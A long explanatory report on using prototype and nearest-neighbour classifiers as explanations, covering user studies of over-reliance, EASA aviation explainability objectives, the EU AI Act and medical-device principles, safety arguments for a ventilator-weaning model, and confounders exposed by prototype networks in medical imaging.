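Across four datasets, one of them real fraud data from a Dutch bank, the simulated analyst always did worst when it ignored distance. When it used distance, it usually ranked alerts better than the model's confidence score did on three of the four datasets. On the fraud data, it typically took at least about 20 displayed cases to beat the confidence score. A person could not read that many files for every alert, but could take in the cases if they were shown as coloured points.

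This shows that the distances contain useful information, but not that people use it as the simulated analyst did. Fraud analysts at the bank tried the display and found it useful and easy to use, but this is again only a rating. Analysts also see only the transactions that the model flags, so they can dismiss false alarms but cannot catch the frauds the model misses.

Numbers may matter less when people can judge similarity for themselves. In the drink-driving study, adding a table of similarities and differences to the nearest case did not significantly change any rating, although how close that case was did affect how convincing participants found the explanation.

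Showing reviewers a neural network's embedding distances could do harm, because those distances may not match the similarities people see. A reviewer who reads "94% similar" beside two unlike patches may well defer to the number. Before displaying embedding distances, an operator should check on a sample of cases that small distances are associated with correct outputs, and then tell reviewers which distances are unusual.

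### Asking for a judgement first

A reviewer who decides on an answer before seeing the model's output can compare the two. Several participants in the study by Chen and colleagues worked this way without being asked. The screen layout affected how easy this was. One participant said that highlighted words made them "think less", whereas people could read the item first and look at the nearest cases afterwards.

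The evidence that it helps to make people answer before they see the model's suggestion is mostly indirect. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues with measures that make people think before they accept an output. These measures improved people's reliance on the system, but participants liked the experience less. Every group in the bird study answered first, so the study has no comparison with people who saw the suggestion straight away. It does show that answering first is not enough protection, because participants who saw similar photographs still gave up about a fifth of their correct answers when the model was wrong.

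People over-rely on a classifier's output partly because checking it takes effort. In five studies described by Casolin and colleagues, Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh this effort against the risk of accepting a wrong output. Over-reliance fell when explanations were easier to understand, and people engaged with them more when good performance paid better. Part-prototype explanations take a lot of effort to check. Participants in HIVE took 13.6 minutes on average to complete a ProtoPNet study and 6.9 minutes for one with GradCAM heatmaps, even though the researchers had simplified the ProtoPNet display. A reviewer with a long queue of scans will be tempted to skip the comparison and accept the diagnosis.

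Reviewers' preferences are a poor guide for choosing a display. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 11 of the 26 participants preferred feature contributions, but 7 of those 11 had made better decisions with nearest cases.

Whether or not recording reviewers' first answers improves individual decisions, it lets an operator measure how the model affects them. Once the true diagnoses are known, the operator can compare each logged first answer with the model's output and the final answer, and count how often the output corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. With only the final answers, the operator can't distinguish a radiologist who missed a tumour by herself from one who saw it and let the classifier change her mind.

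## What do approval rules ask an explanation to do?

A developer who wants to sell a classifier for aircraft maintenance, lending or medicine has to satisfy regulators as well as users. European aviation has the most detailed requirements for explanations, although they are not yet law. The EU's general law on AI, the AI Act, is much briefer on explanations, and most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 or later. Medical-device regulators ask for transparency in general and expect an account of the model's reasoning only when one is available.

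### Aviation: explanations for assessors and for operators

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. The paper defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how an application produces its results, in suitable detail and at a suitable time.

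EASA groups explanations by audience. Development and post-operational explanations are for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who need to know in detail how the model works. Operational explanations are for end users such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers, who need enough information to act on a particular output.

EASA expects development explanations for every system, and operational explanations depending on how much authority the system has. At Level 1A, the system only improves the information available to the user, for example by marking other aircraft on a display, and the existing rules for interfaces are enough. From Level 1B, where the system helps the user to choose, it has to explain its outputs. At Level 2, it can also carry out actions under the user's oversight. At Level 3B, there is no end user to read an operational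 explanation.

One of EASA's example applications is finding damage in X-ray images of aircraft parts. Suppose a part-prototype network labels an X-ray "crack" and displays the matching patches, and an engineer then decides whether to replace the part. The system would probably count as Level 1B, so its developer would have to provide both kinds of explanation.

EASA numbers its objectives for explainability from EXP-01 to EXP-19. The table compares six of them with what a prototype classifier can supply.

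| Objective | What EASA asks for | What the classifier can supply | What the developer must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-02 | Explanations that help to link inputs with outputs, detect bias and show that there is no unintended behaviour | Stored cases with their labels and origins, which an assessor can search for bias | Evidence that the encoder responds to cracks rather than to something else in the image |
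| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence, based on measurements or quantified uncertainty | The hypothesis margin or relative similarity | Evidence that decisions with low values are wrong more often |
| EXP-05 | Monitoring of whether inputs stay within the conditions for which performance is guaranteed | The distance to the nearest case, and a list of rejected inputs | Tests on the unfamiliar inputs expected in service |
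| EXP-09 | Records that can explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user afterwards | Case identifiers, distances, weights and versions | The inputs themselves, and what the user saw and did |
| EXP-12 | An explanation that lets the user assess whether the decision is appropriate | The nearest cases of each label, and the model's record on them | Evidence that users reject wrong outputs more often |
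| EXP-17 | A valid explanation | In a simple classifier, a trace that anyone can recompute | In a network, tests of whether the displayed patches produced the scores |

EXP-03 requires the developer to document the methods used to explain the model as a whole, its individual outputs or both. EASA's examples for image networks include pictures of what a filter responds to and saliency maps, which mark the pixels that influenced an output. The list doesn't include prototypes, but EASA calls it illustrative, so a developer could propose the stored patches as the explanation of the whole model and the matches as the explanation of each output.

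EXP-05 covers the distribution of inputs as well as their range, whereas a maximum distance only checks inputs one at a time. Suppose the system rejects any X-ray more than 1.0 from the nearest stored case, and an ageing X-ray machine gradually raises the average distance from 0.4 to 0.7. The system may still reject very few images, although the images as a group have moved away from the stored cases. An operator who also tracks the average would notice the shift. The distances are already in the log, so this takes little extra effort, but it works only if the encoder places the degraded images farther from the stored cases.

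Operators use the records under EXP-09 to monitor whether people are using the system safely, developers use them to look for drift and faults, and investigators use them to reconstruct accidents. EASA suggests that the records should be detailed enough to determine the nature, time and size of each departure from expected behaviour, and the sequence of inputs and outputs around it. A log of only the neighbours' identifiers and distances would not be enough, because nobody could rerun the encoder without the X-ray. For accidents, the records should also show where communication between the system and its user broke down, which may require images of the user's workstation. If the system is on board an aircraft, the data must be in crashworthy memory.

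### What the operator's explanation must do

EXP-12 is hard for prototype displays to meet because it requires that people be able to use an explanation to judge the decision, not just find it clear and convincing. Participants in *HIVE* often could not judge decisions using ProtoPNet's explanations.

EASA suggests that an explanation contain more than a list of matches, including the goal of the decision, the context of the training, the weight of each factor, the sources of the data, and any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk. A nearest-neighbour classifier with learned weights can supply the weights and the origin of each case, but not the goal or the trade-off, because neither appears in its calculation. The developer would have to cover those in the user's training, which EASA accepts as a contribution to explainability and calls "latent explainability".

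EXP-13 to EXP-16 deal with detail and timing. In an urgent situation, EASA expects a short explanation, or one that comes after the decision, with more detail on request. A nearest-neighbour classifier suits this well because the screen could first show the closest case and the closest case with the other label, then list all the voting cases if the engineer asks. A part-prototype network whose decision rests on hundreds of matches is harder to explain this way, because a short list of matches may not be enough to determine the decision.

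The objective closest to faithfulness is EXP-17, under which the developer should "ensure the validity of the specified explanation". EASA suggests ways to meet each of EXP-11 to EXP-16 but does not explain how to establish validity under EXP-17. A developer could display ProtoTree's enlarged maps and call them valid because the model produced them. An assessor should not accept that claim without a test such as deleting the highlighted pixels, on which those maps did badly.

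Two further objectives concern alarms raised by monitoring. EXP-18 calls for training and procedures for handling the alarms, and EXP-19 calls for timely information about unsafe conditions so that the user can take corrective action. A message that the nearest stored X-ray is too far away would give the engineer a reason to distrust the label, but she would still need to know what to do next, such as take another X-ray or inspect the part by hand.

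### Learning assurance and its limits

A developer needs evidence about a model's performance even when its explanations are good. EASA calls this evidence learning assurance. It consists of planned work to show that the developer has found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements, copes with new data and is robust. EASA treats this evidence as a prerequisite for explainability and writes that "without this confidence, AI explainability is impractical". It also acknowledges that learning assurance may not make the inner design of a neural network transparent enough, so the developer needs explanations as well.

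Case-based classifiers have an advantage when an assessor reviews the data, which EASA wants to be correct, complete and representative. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the stored data are most of the model, so an assessor who checks their labels and counts how many X-rays came from each type of machine is also checking the decision rule. In a deep prototype network, the same checks cover the displayed patches but not the thousands of other images used to train the encoder.

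Measuring how the classifier performs on new data requires test data that is separate from the case base, and it is easy to mix the two. If an engineer copies the test X-rays into the case base, each one becomes its own nearest case at a distance of zero, and a classifier with k = 1 appears to make no mistakes. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the rules EASA has since proposed, EASA lists traceable data and independence between data sets among the requirements.

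The proposed rules would also affect how a case base grows. EASA told Halldale that it does not permit continuous learning during certified operations. Developers must train offline and introduce updates through a controlled, documented process. Storing a new case changes a nearest-neighbour classifier without any training, so the "retain" step of case-based reasoning would probably count as an update. An engineer who found an unusual crack could then save the X-ray for the next version but could not add it to the case base in service.

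EASA also limits how much may depend on machine learning. Aviation developers give each software or hardware item an assurance level, with A for items whose failure would have the worst consequences. For systems trained on labelled data, EASA will initially accept only items below level B. For those trained on unlabelled data, it will accept only items at level D. A method such as ProtoSSL, which learns its prototypes before it is trained on any diagnoses, might face the stricter limit if a developer adapted it for aircraft.

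These limits apply equally to a two-feature nearest-neighbour classifier and a deep network with millions of parameters. EASA observes that high safety standards are pushing some applicants towards knowledge-based methods, which reason from explicit facts and rules, but Issue 02 does not cover those methods. It does allow for opaque models whose developers cannot open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective, though other safeguards may then have to address the remaining risk.

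In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that a tool may not need qualification, a formal demonstration that it is fit for its purpose, if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool's level of qualification should match the risk. An engineer who examines every X-ray herself might therefore provide the required verification. One who only compares the patches on the screen probably would not, because the classifier chose those patches, and they may show nothing suspicious when it has missed a crack.

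### How far the aviation rules have got

EASA describes the objectives in Issue 02 as usable but not definitive. They can still matter for a particular product, because EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions. These are requirements for products with features that the general rules do not cover.

The first formal proposal was Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

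A second proposal is meant to connect this general framework to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets the terms of the rulemaking and lists the regulations EASA may amend, including those on aircraft design, maintenance, pilots and air traffic control. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) dated the second proposal to 2026, but AVweb still described it as a future step in September 2026. Developers therefore do not yet have final rules to comply with.

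The technical guidance is also changing. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. The draft adds advanced automation, symbolic AI (reasoning with explicit rules) and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error). The rulemaking is still based on Issue 02.

Developers will also need an industry standard with detailed methods. The aviation standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are jointly developing one, ED-324/ARP6983. EASA described it as still in progress in 2024 and expects to use it to complete its own suggested methods of compliance.

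### The EU AI Act: instructions, oversight and answers to individuals

The AI Act distinguishes the provider of a system, usually its developer, from the deployer, who uses it. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, so the loan classifier from earlier sections would normally count as high-risk. The European Commission published draft guidance on which other systems are high-risk and took comments until 23 June 2026 (Digital Watch, *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act*, 2026). EASA's proposed rules are meant to introduce the corresponding requirements for aviation.

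Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also give deployers instructions that cover, among other things, the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps to explain its output, but only "where applicable". A provider could therefore comply without displaying an explanation of each decision.

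A prototype classifier makes some of these instructions easier to write. The provider can state where the stored cases came from, what the distances measure and when the system declines to decide. The instructions should also warn the lender that a large margin does not mean a high probability that the decision is right. The accuracy figures have to come from tests, since case lists cannot supply them.

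Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias.

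Rejected inputs and unusual distances help reviewers notice anomalies, and the nearest cases help a loan officer interpret an output. But the officer can override a refusal only if the lender gives her the authority and time. Automation bias is harder to address, because seeing similar examples can make people more likely to follow wrong advice. The provider could show the model's record on the neighbouring cases, which seemed to help in one small study. Article 14 requires awareness of the bias but sets no limit on how many wrong outputs reviewers may accept, so a provider could arguably comply with a warning and some training, even if reviewers still accepted most of the errors.

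Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the deployer bases the decision on a high-risk system that the Act lists, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. *Explain Yourself* (Evans, Nance and colleagues, 2025) notes that EU and UK data-protection laws also uphold a right to an explanation of automated decisions with significant effects.

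In the original loan query, the lender could tell the applicant that the classifier recommended refusal because her application was closer to a refused one than to a successful one, and that a loan officer agreed. It could add that her missed payments counted in her favour by 3 and her debt against her by 4. This explains the classifier's part well without disclosing the file of the customer in Case B, but it doesn't give the loan officer's own reasons, which the lender has to record separately. The article does not expressly entitle the applicant to a counterfactual, although "you would have got the loan with £2,500 less debt" might be more useful to her than either neighbour.

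If the lender used a twin system, an explanation that only listed the nearest cases could hardly be meaningful under Article 86, because those cases had no role in the decision. The Act does not set a test for whether the cases had a role, so the applicant could not easily find out.

An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has delayed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it took effect on 27 July and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a lender should check its date separately.

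### Medical devices: reasoning "when available"

In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles titled *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*. They define transparency as how clearly a manufacturer communicates appropriate information about a device to the people concerned. That information includes the device's intended use, development and performance and, "when available", its logic, meaning how it reached a result. A manufacturer can therefore follow the principles with an opaque network if it communicates the rest clearly.

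A classifier that compares a scan with stored cases has more logic to communicate. A radiologist could see which scans determined the label, how close they were and which hospitals they came from. Counting the stored scans by age group or scanner type would also reveal gaps in the data. But the principles also call for performance and known limitations, which a list of cases doesn't provide. If the case base contains only four scans of patients under 30, the manufacturer knows to be careful with young patients but still has to measure how often the classifier misdiagnoses them.

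The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national authorities, says in its 2025 principles, *Good machine learning practice for medical device development*, that developers should assess how well the clinician and the model perform together, not only the model by itself. A prototype classifier's output cannot measure this joint performance, so the manufacturer needs a study of clinicians using the actual display.

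EASA's objectives, these articles of the AI Act and the medical principles give no preference to models that are interpretable by design, and no exemption from testing. US law comes closest to rewarding a readable explanation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain software that makes recommendations to health professionals does not count as a medical device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

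The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images or signals, so it would not cover a part-prototype network for X-rays or heart traces. A prototype classifier that works on patients' records might qualify, but the condition concerns what the doctor can review, not the type of model. A list of the three most similar patients would meet this condition only if the doctor could see why they were similar and judge whether those similarities mattered for her own patient. If an encoder had measured the similarity, she could read the three records but could not check the distances used to select them.

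## When does an explanation count as evidence in a safety argument?

Regulators ask for explanations alongside test results, but a developer still has to show how the two together support the claim that a system is acceptably safe. Safety engineers do this with a safety argument, a structured set of claims, each backed by evidence. An explanation can be evidence for a claim if it would probably have looked different had the claim been false. For example, if a network had learned to recognise a hospital's X-rays by the lettering in the corner, some of its prototypes would probably show lettering. An assessor who finds only lungs in the prototypes therefore has some evidence that the network does not rely on the lettering. She has hardly any evidence that the diagnoses are right, because a network that confused two lung diseases could also have prototypes that show only lungs.

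### Taking patients off a ventilator

*The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) presents a partial safety argument for a neural network in intensive care. The network predicts whether a patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. If staff remove the breathing tube too early, they may have to put it back urgently. If they wait too long, the patient suffers needless discomfort and a continuing risk of pneumonia. The main claim is therefore that the network meets a safety requirement for timely predictions.

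They drew the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard format for safety arguments. Each claim splits into narrower claims until evidence can support one directly. Notes beside the claims give context, such as the model and requirement involved. A diamond marks any claim that still needs support. The table simplifies the tree. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

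| Claim | Evidence | Marked as incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| The data are accurate, complete, balanced and relevant | None in this argument | Yes |
| The choice of model weighed performance against explainability | Comparison of six types of model | No |
| Training respected the safety requirement | Explanation: the training patients who most influenced a prediction | Yes |
| The software is correctly built | None in this argument | Yes |
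| The network performs well | AUROC of 0.923 | No |
| Predictions rest on clinically relevant factors | Explanation: a ranking of the measurements by importance | No |
| The network is robust | Explanation: counterfactuals for one patient | Yes |

Jia and colleagues used the explanation that supports the claim about training to help decide which patients to train on. Some patients had needed the tube put back within 48 hours, so they trained one network with this group and one without it. Accuracy hardly differed, so they picked a test patient for whom the two networks disagreed and the network trained without the group was right. They then estimated how much each training patient had influenced the other network's wrong prediction. Three of the 15 most harmful examples came from the group, and the group's most influential patients more often worsened the prediction than improved it, so they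 left the group out. This is weak evidence because it concerns a single prediction, and because a group that made up a fifth of the training data would be expected to supply three of the 15 by chance. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, an engineer could delete the group and recount the votes for every test patient.

The ranking of measurements is better evidence. Sedation ranked first, followed by the oxygen supplied, the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures, and ethnicity, gender and age scored close to zero. Clinicians and a published checklist supported this order. If the network had relied heavily on ethnicity, the ranking would probably have shown it.

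But the ranking might look equally sensible if the network had learned to predict what the staff were about to do. Staff choose the ventilator's mode, and only some modes suit a patient who is starting to breathe unaided. The published counterfactuals change the prediction to "ready", and in all of them the mode has changed and the patient has completed a trial of unaided breathing. Clinicians would agree that both matter, but both may also be signs that the staff already think the patient is nearly ready. If so, the network would add little to their judgement.

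The counterfactuals were meant to support the claim of robustness. A program found three sets of changes that would reverse the prediction for a 78-year-old woman, the smallest of which altered five values. Jia and colleagues treat five as the minimum and as a sign of robustness, though they acknowledge that one patient is not enough. The program did not prove that changing only four values could not reverse the prediction. A robustness certificate could rule out a reversal from any change below a stated size.

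They conclude that explanations are valuable but insufficient, and that this evidence does not justify using the network on patients. Clinical trials would often be necessary, along with established software checks such as searching the code for faults and measuring how much of it the tests exercise. They also found that researchers disagree on how to evaluate explanation methods. In one study, both simple gradients and GradCAM, the heatmap method that *HIVE* tested, passed the checks, while in another only GradCAM was rated highly. Their argument therefore includes separate claims that the chosen explanation methods were reasonable.

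### Confounders that prototypes exposed

A confounder is a feature that appears with a class in the training data without being a real sign of it, such as the lettering on one hospital's images. Prototypes have helped people find confounders and, in some cases, remove them.

Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) first applied ProtoPNet unchanged to mammograms in *IAIA-BL*. It did well on held-out validation images, but its accuracy did not show that it was using medically irrelevant parts of the image.

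Their images showed breast masses in patients of a single hospital system. The task was to decide whether the edge of a mass was well defined, blurred or spiky, since a spiky edge suggests cancer. To correct the network, a radiologist marked the relevant part of the edge on 30 images, and the other images used a rough rectangle around the mass instead. Training then penalised a prototype for responding outside the marked area or rectangle, or for responding at all to an image of another class. The final network has 11 prototypes, few enough for a radiologist to inspect them all.

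The table gives results for 78 test images. The last two columns show the share of the most strongly highlighted pixels that lay inside the mass and inside the part of the edge that the radiologist had marked.

| Network | AUROC for type of edge | Inside the mass | Inside the marked edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA-BL | 0.951 | 94% | 41% |
| ProtoPNet | 0.911 | 51% | 24% |
| Ordinary network with GradCAM | 0.947 | 45% | 21% |

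An assessor who saw only the AUROC column could not have told the corrected and ordinary networks apart. The figures for highlighted pixels differ much more between the two networks, so they give the assessor evidence that was missing from tests on the same hospital's images.

The measurements by Barnett and colleagues are not conclusive, because they were made on enlarged similarity maps, which can highlight the wrong place, and the training penalty had acted on the same maps. Deleting the highlighted pixels would test whether the penalty changed the network as much as it changed the maps. Even on these maps, 59% of the highlighted pixels lay outside the marked edge.

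IAIA-BL then predicts whether a mass is malignant from its three edge scores alone. On 75 images, its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an ordinary network that could use the whole image and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information. The confidence intervals overlap. IAIA-BL was not tested on images from other hospitals, so it is unknown whether removing the confounders made the network more reliable elsewhere.

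Marking images by hand takes a lot of work. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) introduced ProtoPDebug, in which people judge prototypes instead. For each prototype, a person views the best-matching training images and flags any highlighted patch that looks like a confounder. The program stores the flagged patches and retrains the network with a penalty on prototypes that resemble them. The person can also approve good patches, and retraining then rewards the network for keeping them. The process repeats until nobody finds another confounder.

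ProtoPDebug was tested on photographs of five bird species, with coloured squares added to the training images of three species but not to the test images. With one flagged example of each square, it did as well as a network trained on clean photographs. The method from IAIA-BL did worse than that network, even with every training image marked.

The final version of *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* also describes a test with real backgrounds, using five species for which the background had a particularly strong effect. Ten laypeople took part in each round. They took six seconds per image on average and agreed 96% of the time. In the first round they flagged branches and sky. After retraining, the network had dropped most of these, but one species now had a prototype of the sea, which a further correction removed. The average F1 score, which combines the share of a class's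 members that the network finds with how often it is right when it names that class, rose from 0.56 to 0.69.

The sea prototype shows assessors that a network retrained to remove one confounder can pick up a new one. Even after a developer reports having found and removed a confounder, someone has to inspect the retrained network's prototypes again.

A test on chest X-rays was closer to clinical use. The training set had 250 images from patients with COVID-19 and 7,390 from people without it. DeGrave and colleagues had shown that a classifier trained on these data relied on markings and traces of how the images were taken. Bontempelli and colleagues tested on 1,744 images from other collections, 597 of them positive. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 over several rounds of correction that used feedback from people in their own laboratory. The improvement is large, but the result is still poor. If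 F1 refers to the positive class, a program that called every X-ray positive would score 0.51.

PIP-Net is quicker to correct, because a person can switch off a prototype without retraining. Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) tried this on images of fractures and skin cancer in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*. According to the abstract, the prototypes made it easy to spot labelling errors and text in X-rays, and people could correct the network by disabling unwanted prototypes. Disabling a prototype leaves the encoder unchanged, so an assessor need not inspect the remaining prototypes again. But some of them may respond to the same text less visibly, so the developer should also test the network on X-rays with the text removed.

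Later medical work has extended both designs. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (2024) uses prototypes of different sizes for the edges of breast masses, and *PIPNet3D* (2024) applies the PIP-Net approach to brain scans for Alzheimer's disease.

PIP-Net performed poorly in an independent test reported in *MedicalPatchNet* (2025), which introduces a rival design. The test used 668 chest X-rays with 14 possible labels, and PIP-Net produced meaningful predictions for only two of them, "no finding" (AUROC 0.84) and "support devices" (AUROC 0.61). The other 12 labels scored zero on every measure. A network that gave every image the same score would have an AUROC of 0.5, so these zeros probably reflect a failure to produce usable output rather than real performance. The rival design's developers may also not have found the best settings for PIP-Net. Still, the result is a reason not to carry evidence over from one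 medical task to another, even when the design is the same.

### Interpretable models or thorough validation?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. As Jia and colleagues summarise her reasoning, an explanation added to an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model completely could replace it. Rudin also helped develop ProtoPNet and IAIA-BL.

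Her argument is strong for a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, where the explanation and the calculation are the same, but weaker for part-prototype networks. Their similarity scores and weights produce the decision, but the program draws the boxes and maps afterwards, so the boxes and maps can be wrong in the way she describes. Barnett and colleagues say one advantage of IAIA-BL is a guarantee that the explanation matches the model's reasoning, but this guarantee covers the sum of the scores and not the maps.

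Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that current explanation methods offer false hope in health care, and that thorough validation is a more direct route to safety. Jia and colleagues take their point to be that explanations describe what a model does without establishing whether it should do so. This applies to prototypes too. A display can show that a network matched two spiky edges, but someone still has to know that spiky edges suggest cancer and check how often the network is right.

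Jia and colleagues accept the objection but reply that nobody should expect an explanation to do this alone, since its role is to give clinicians something to judge. They also prefer an interpretable model if it performs about as well as an opaque one. But on the ventilator data, the best model of a kind usually considered interpretable had an AUROC of 0.827, against 0.923 for the neural network, so they chose the network and explained it afterwards. The case for interpretable models therefore depends partly on how much accuracy they lose on the task.

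Another reply is that validation estimates how often a model is wrong but does not identify the patients for whom it is wrong. Barnett and colleagues designed IAIA-BL to alert radiologists when its reasoning for a prediction is faulty. This would be a great advantage if radiologists noticed the faults, but Barnett and colleagues left studies of radiologists using the system to future work. In the studies of other displays, people often accepted wrong outputs.

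ProtoPNet passed validation on the mammograms, and inspection exposed the problem. But the validation images came from the same hospital system as the training images and probably contained the same confounders. Testing on images from elsewhere might have exposed the problem too, as it did for COVID-19, so the case does not settle the dispute in favour of explanation. When testing does expose a problem, inspection helps to find the cause, which a low score does not identify.

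Inspecting what a network has learned and testing it on new data can also each miss problems that the other would reveal. Suppose hospitals everywhere use portable X-ray machines for their sickest patients. A network that recognised portable machines could do well at every hospital, and only inspection would show that it relied on them. But if a scanner gives the whole image a slightly different texture, a patch with that texture may look like ordinary lung, so only testing on other scanners would reveal the problem.

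### Traceable, faithful, sufficient, correct

An assessor who has established one of these properties may be tempted to assume the next.

A decision can be traceable even when its explanation is unfaithful. Suppose a lender's nearest-neighbour classifier (k = 1) refuses an applicant because her closest match is Case B, a previously refused customer, and the log contains everything needed to repeat the calculation. The software then shows her a different refused customer as the basis for the decision, because that case is more persuasive. An auditor can trace the decision to Case B, but the applicant has received a false explanation.

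A faithful explanation can be insufficient. Suppose a classifier decides loan applications by a majority vote of the three nearest past cases, and its explanation truthfully reports only that the nearest case was a refusal at a distance of 1 and that it voted. Two applicants with the same nearest case at the same distance would receive identical explanations, but they could get different decisions. One is refused because her other two neighbours were also refusals, while the other gets a loan because his other two neighbours got theirs.

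*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes a sufficient explanation as one that logically implies the prediction, but the prediction can still be wrong. If k = 1, the case base is fixed, and case B is labelled "refuse", then "the nearest case is B" is a sufficient explanation, because the classifier refuses every applicant for whom it is true. If a clerk entered the wrong label for B, the classifier will refuse all of them because of that mistake.

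### What 300 sensible explanations prove

A certifier cannot read every explanation, so she might draw 300 decisions at random from those the system makes in service and ask an expert whether each explanation makes sense. Suppose the expert finds all 300 sensible. If a fraction p of all explanations were senseless, the probability of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If 1% of explanations were senseless, the probability that the expert would find none in a sample of 300 would be 0.99^300, or about 0.049. Higher rates would make this even less likely, so the certifier can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of explanations are senseless. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limit, so she would need about 3,000 explanations, with none senseless, to lower it to 0.1%. If the expert had found one senseless explanation among the 300, the limit would have been about 1.6%.

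The limit applies to the whole stream of decisions. If only 12 of the 300 scans came from a new scanner, the limit for that scanner is 22%. The overall limit also holds only if the expert recognises every senseless explanation. If she misses half of them, it doubles to about 2%. The certifier has to draw a new sample after any retraining.

The sample does not directly measure how often the system is wrong. A classifier that is wrong 2% of the time and one that is wrong 40% of the time would both pass if their explanations always looked sensible. This is plausible, since participants in *HIVE* believed more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions after seeing the explanations.

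To put an upper bound on the error rate, the certifier needs the true answers for the sampled decisions. If 15 of the 300 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, and she can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 7.6%. She can use the same 300 decisions to check the explanations, but an expert can judge an explanation in minutes, whereas finding out the true diagnosis may take months. A developer may therefore be tempted to offer only the check of the explanations.

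### A worked example

The table illustrates how a developer might divide the evidence for a nearest-prototype classifier that nobody has built or tested. The classifier does the same task as the ventilator network, but without an encoder. It stores 20 prototypes, each a real patient's measurements at a particular hour, with ten labelled "ready" and ten "not ready". It compares a new patient with these prototypes on 25 measurements, using fixed scales and learned weights.

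| Claim | What prototypes and distances contribute | What testing, data checks or monitoring must add |
|---|---|---|
| The training data suit the purpose | 20 records that clinicians can check in full against the patients' files | Checks of the other training records, and counts of patients by age, illness and hospital |
| The classifier relies on relevant measurements | The learned weights, and each measurement's contribution to a decision | Tests without the measurements that reflect staff decisions, such as ventilator mode, and tests at other hospitals |
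| Its advice is timely | Nothing direct | The rates of premature and late advice for patients not used in training, then a clinical trial |
| Small measurement errors do not change the advice | A robustness certificate for each decision | The size of real measurement errors, and the share of decisions whose certificate covers them |
| Unfamiliar patients go to a clinician without advice | The distance to the nearest prototype, with a maximum | Tests on unusual patients, counting those the classifier wrongly accepts and the ordinary ones it rejects |
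| Clinicians reject wrong advice | The nearest prototype of each label, with both distances | A study in which clinicians see a known number of wrong recommendations |
| The classifier remains safe in use | Logged distances, which may reveal a change in the patients | Records of how many patients need the tube back within 48 hours and how long others wait, and new tests after every update |
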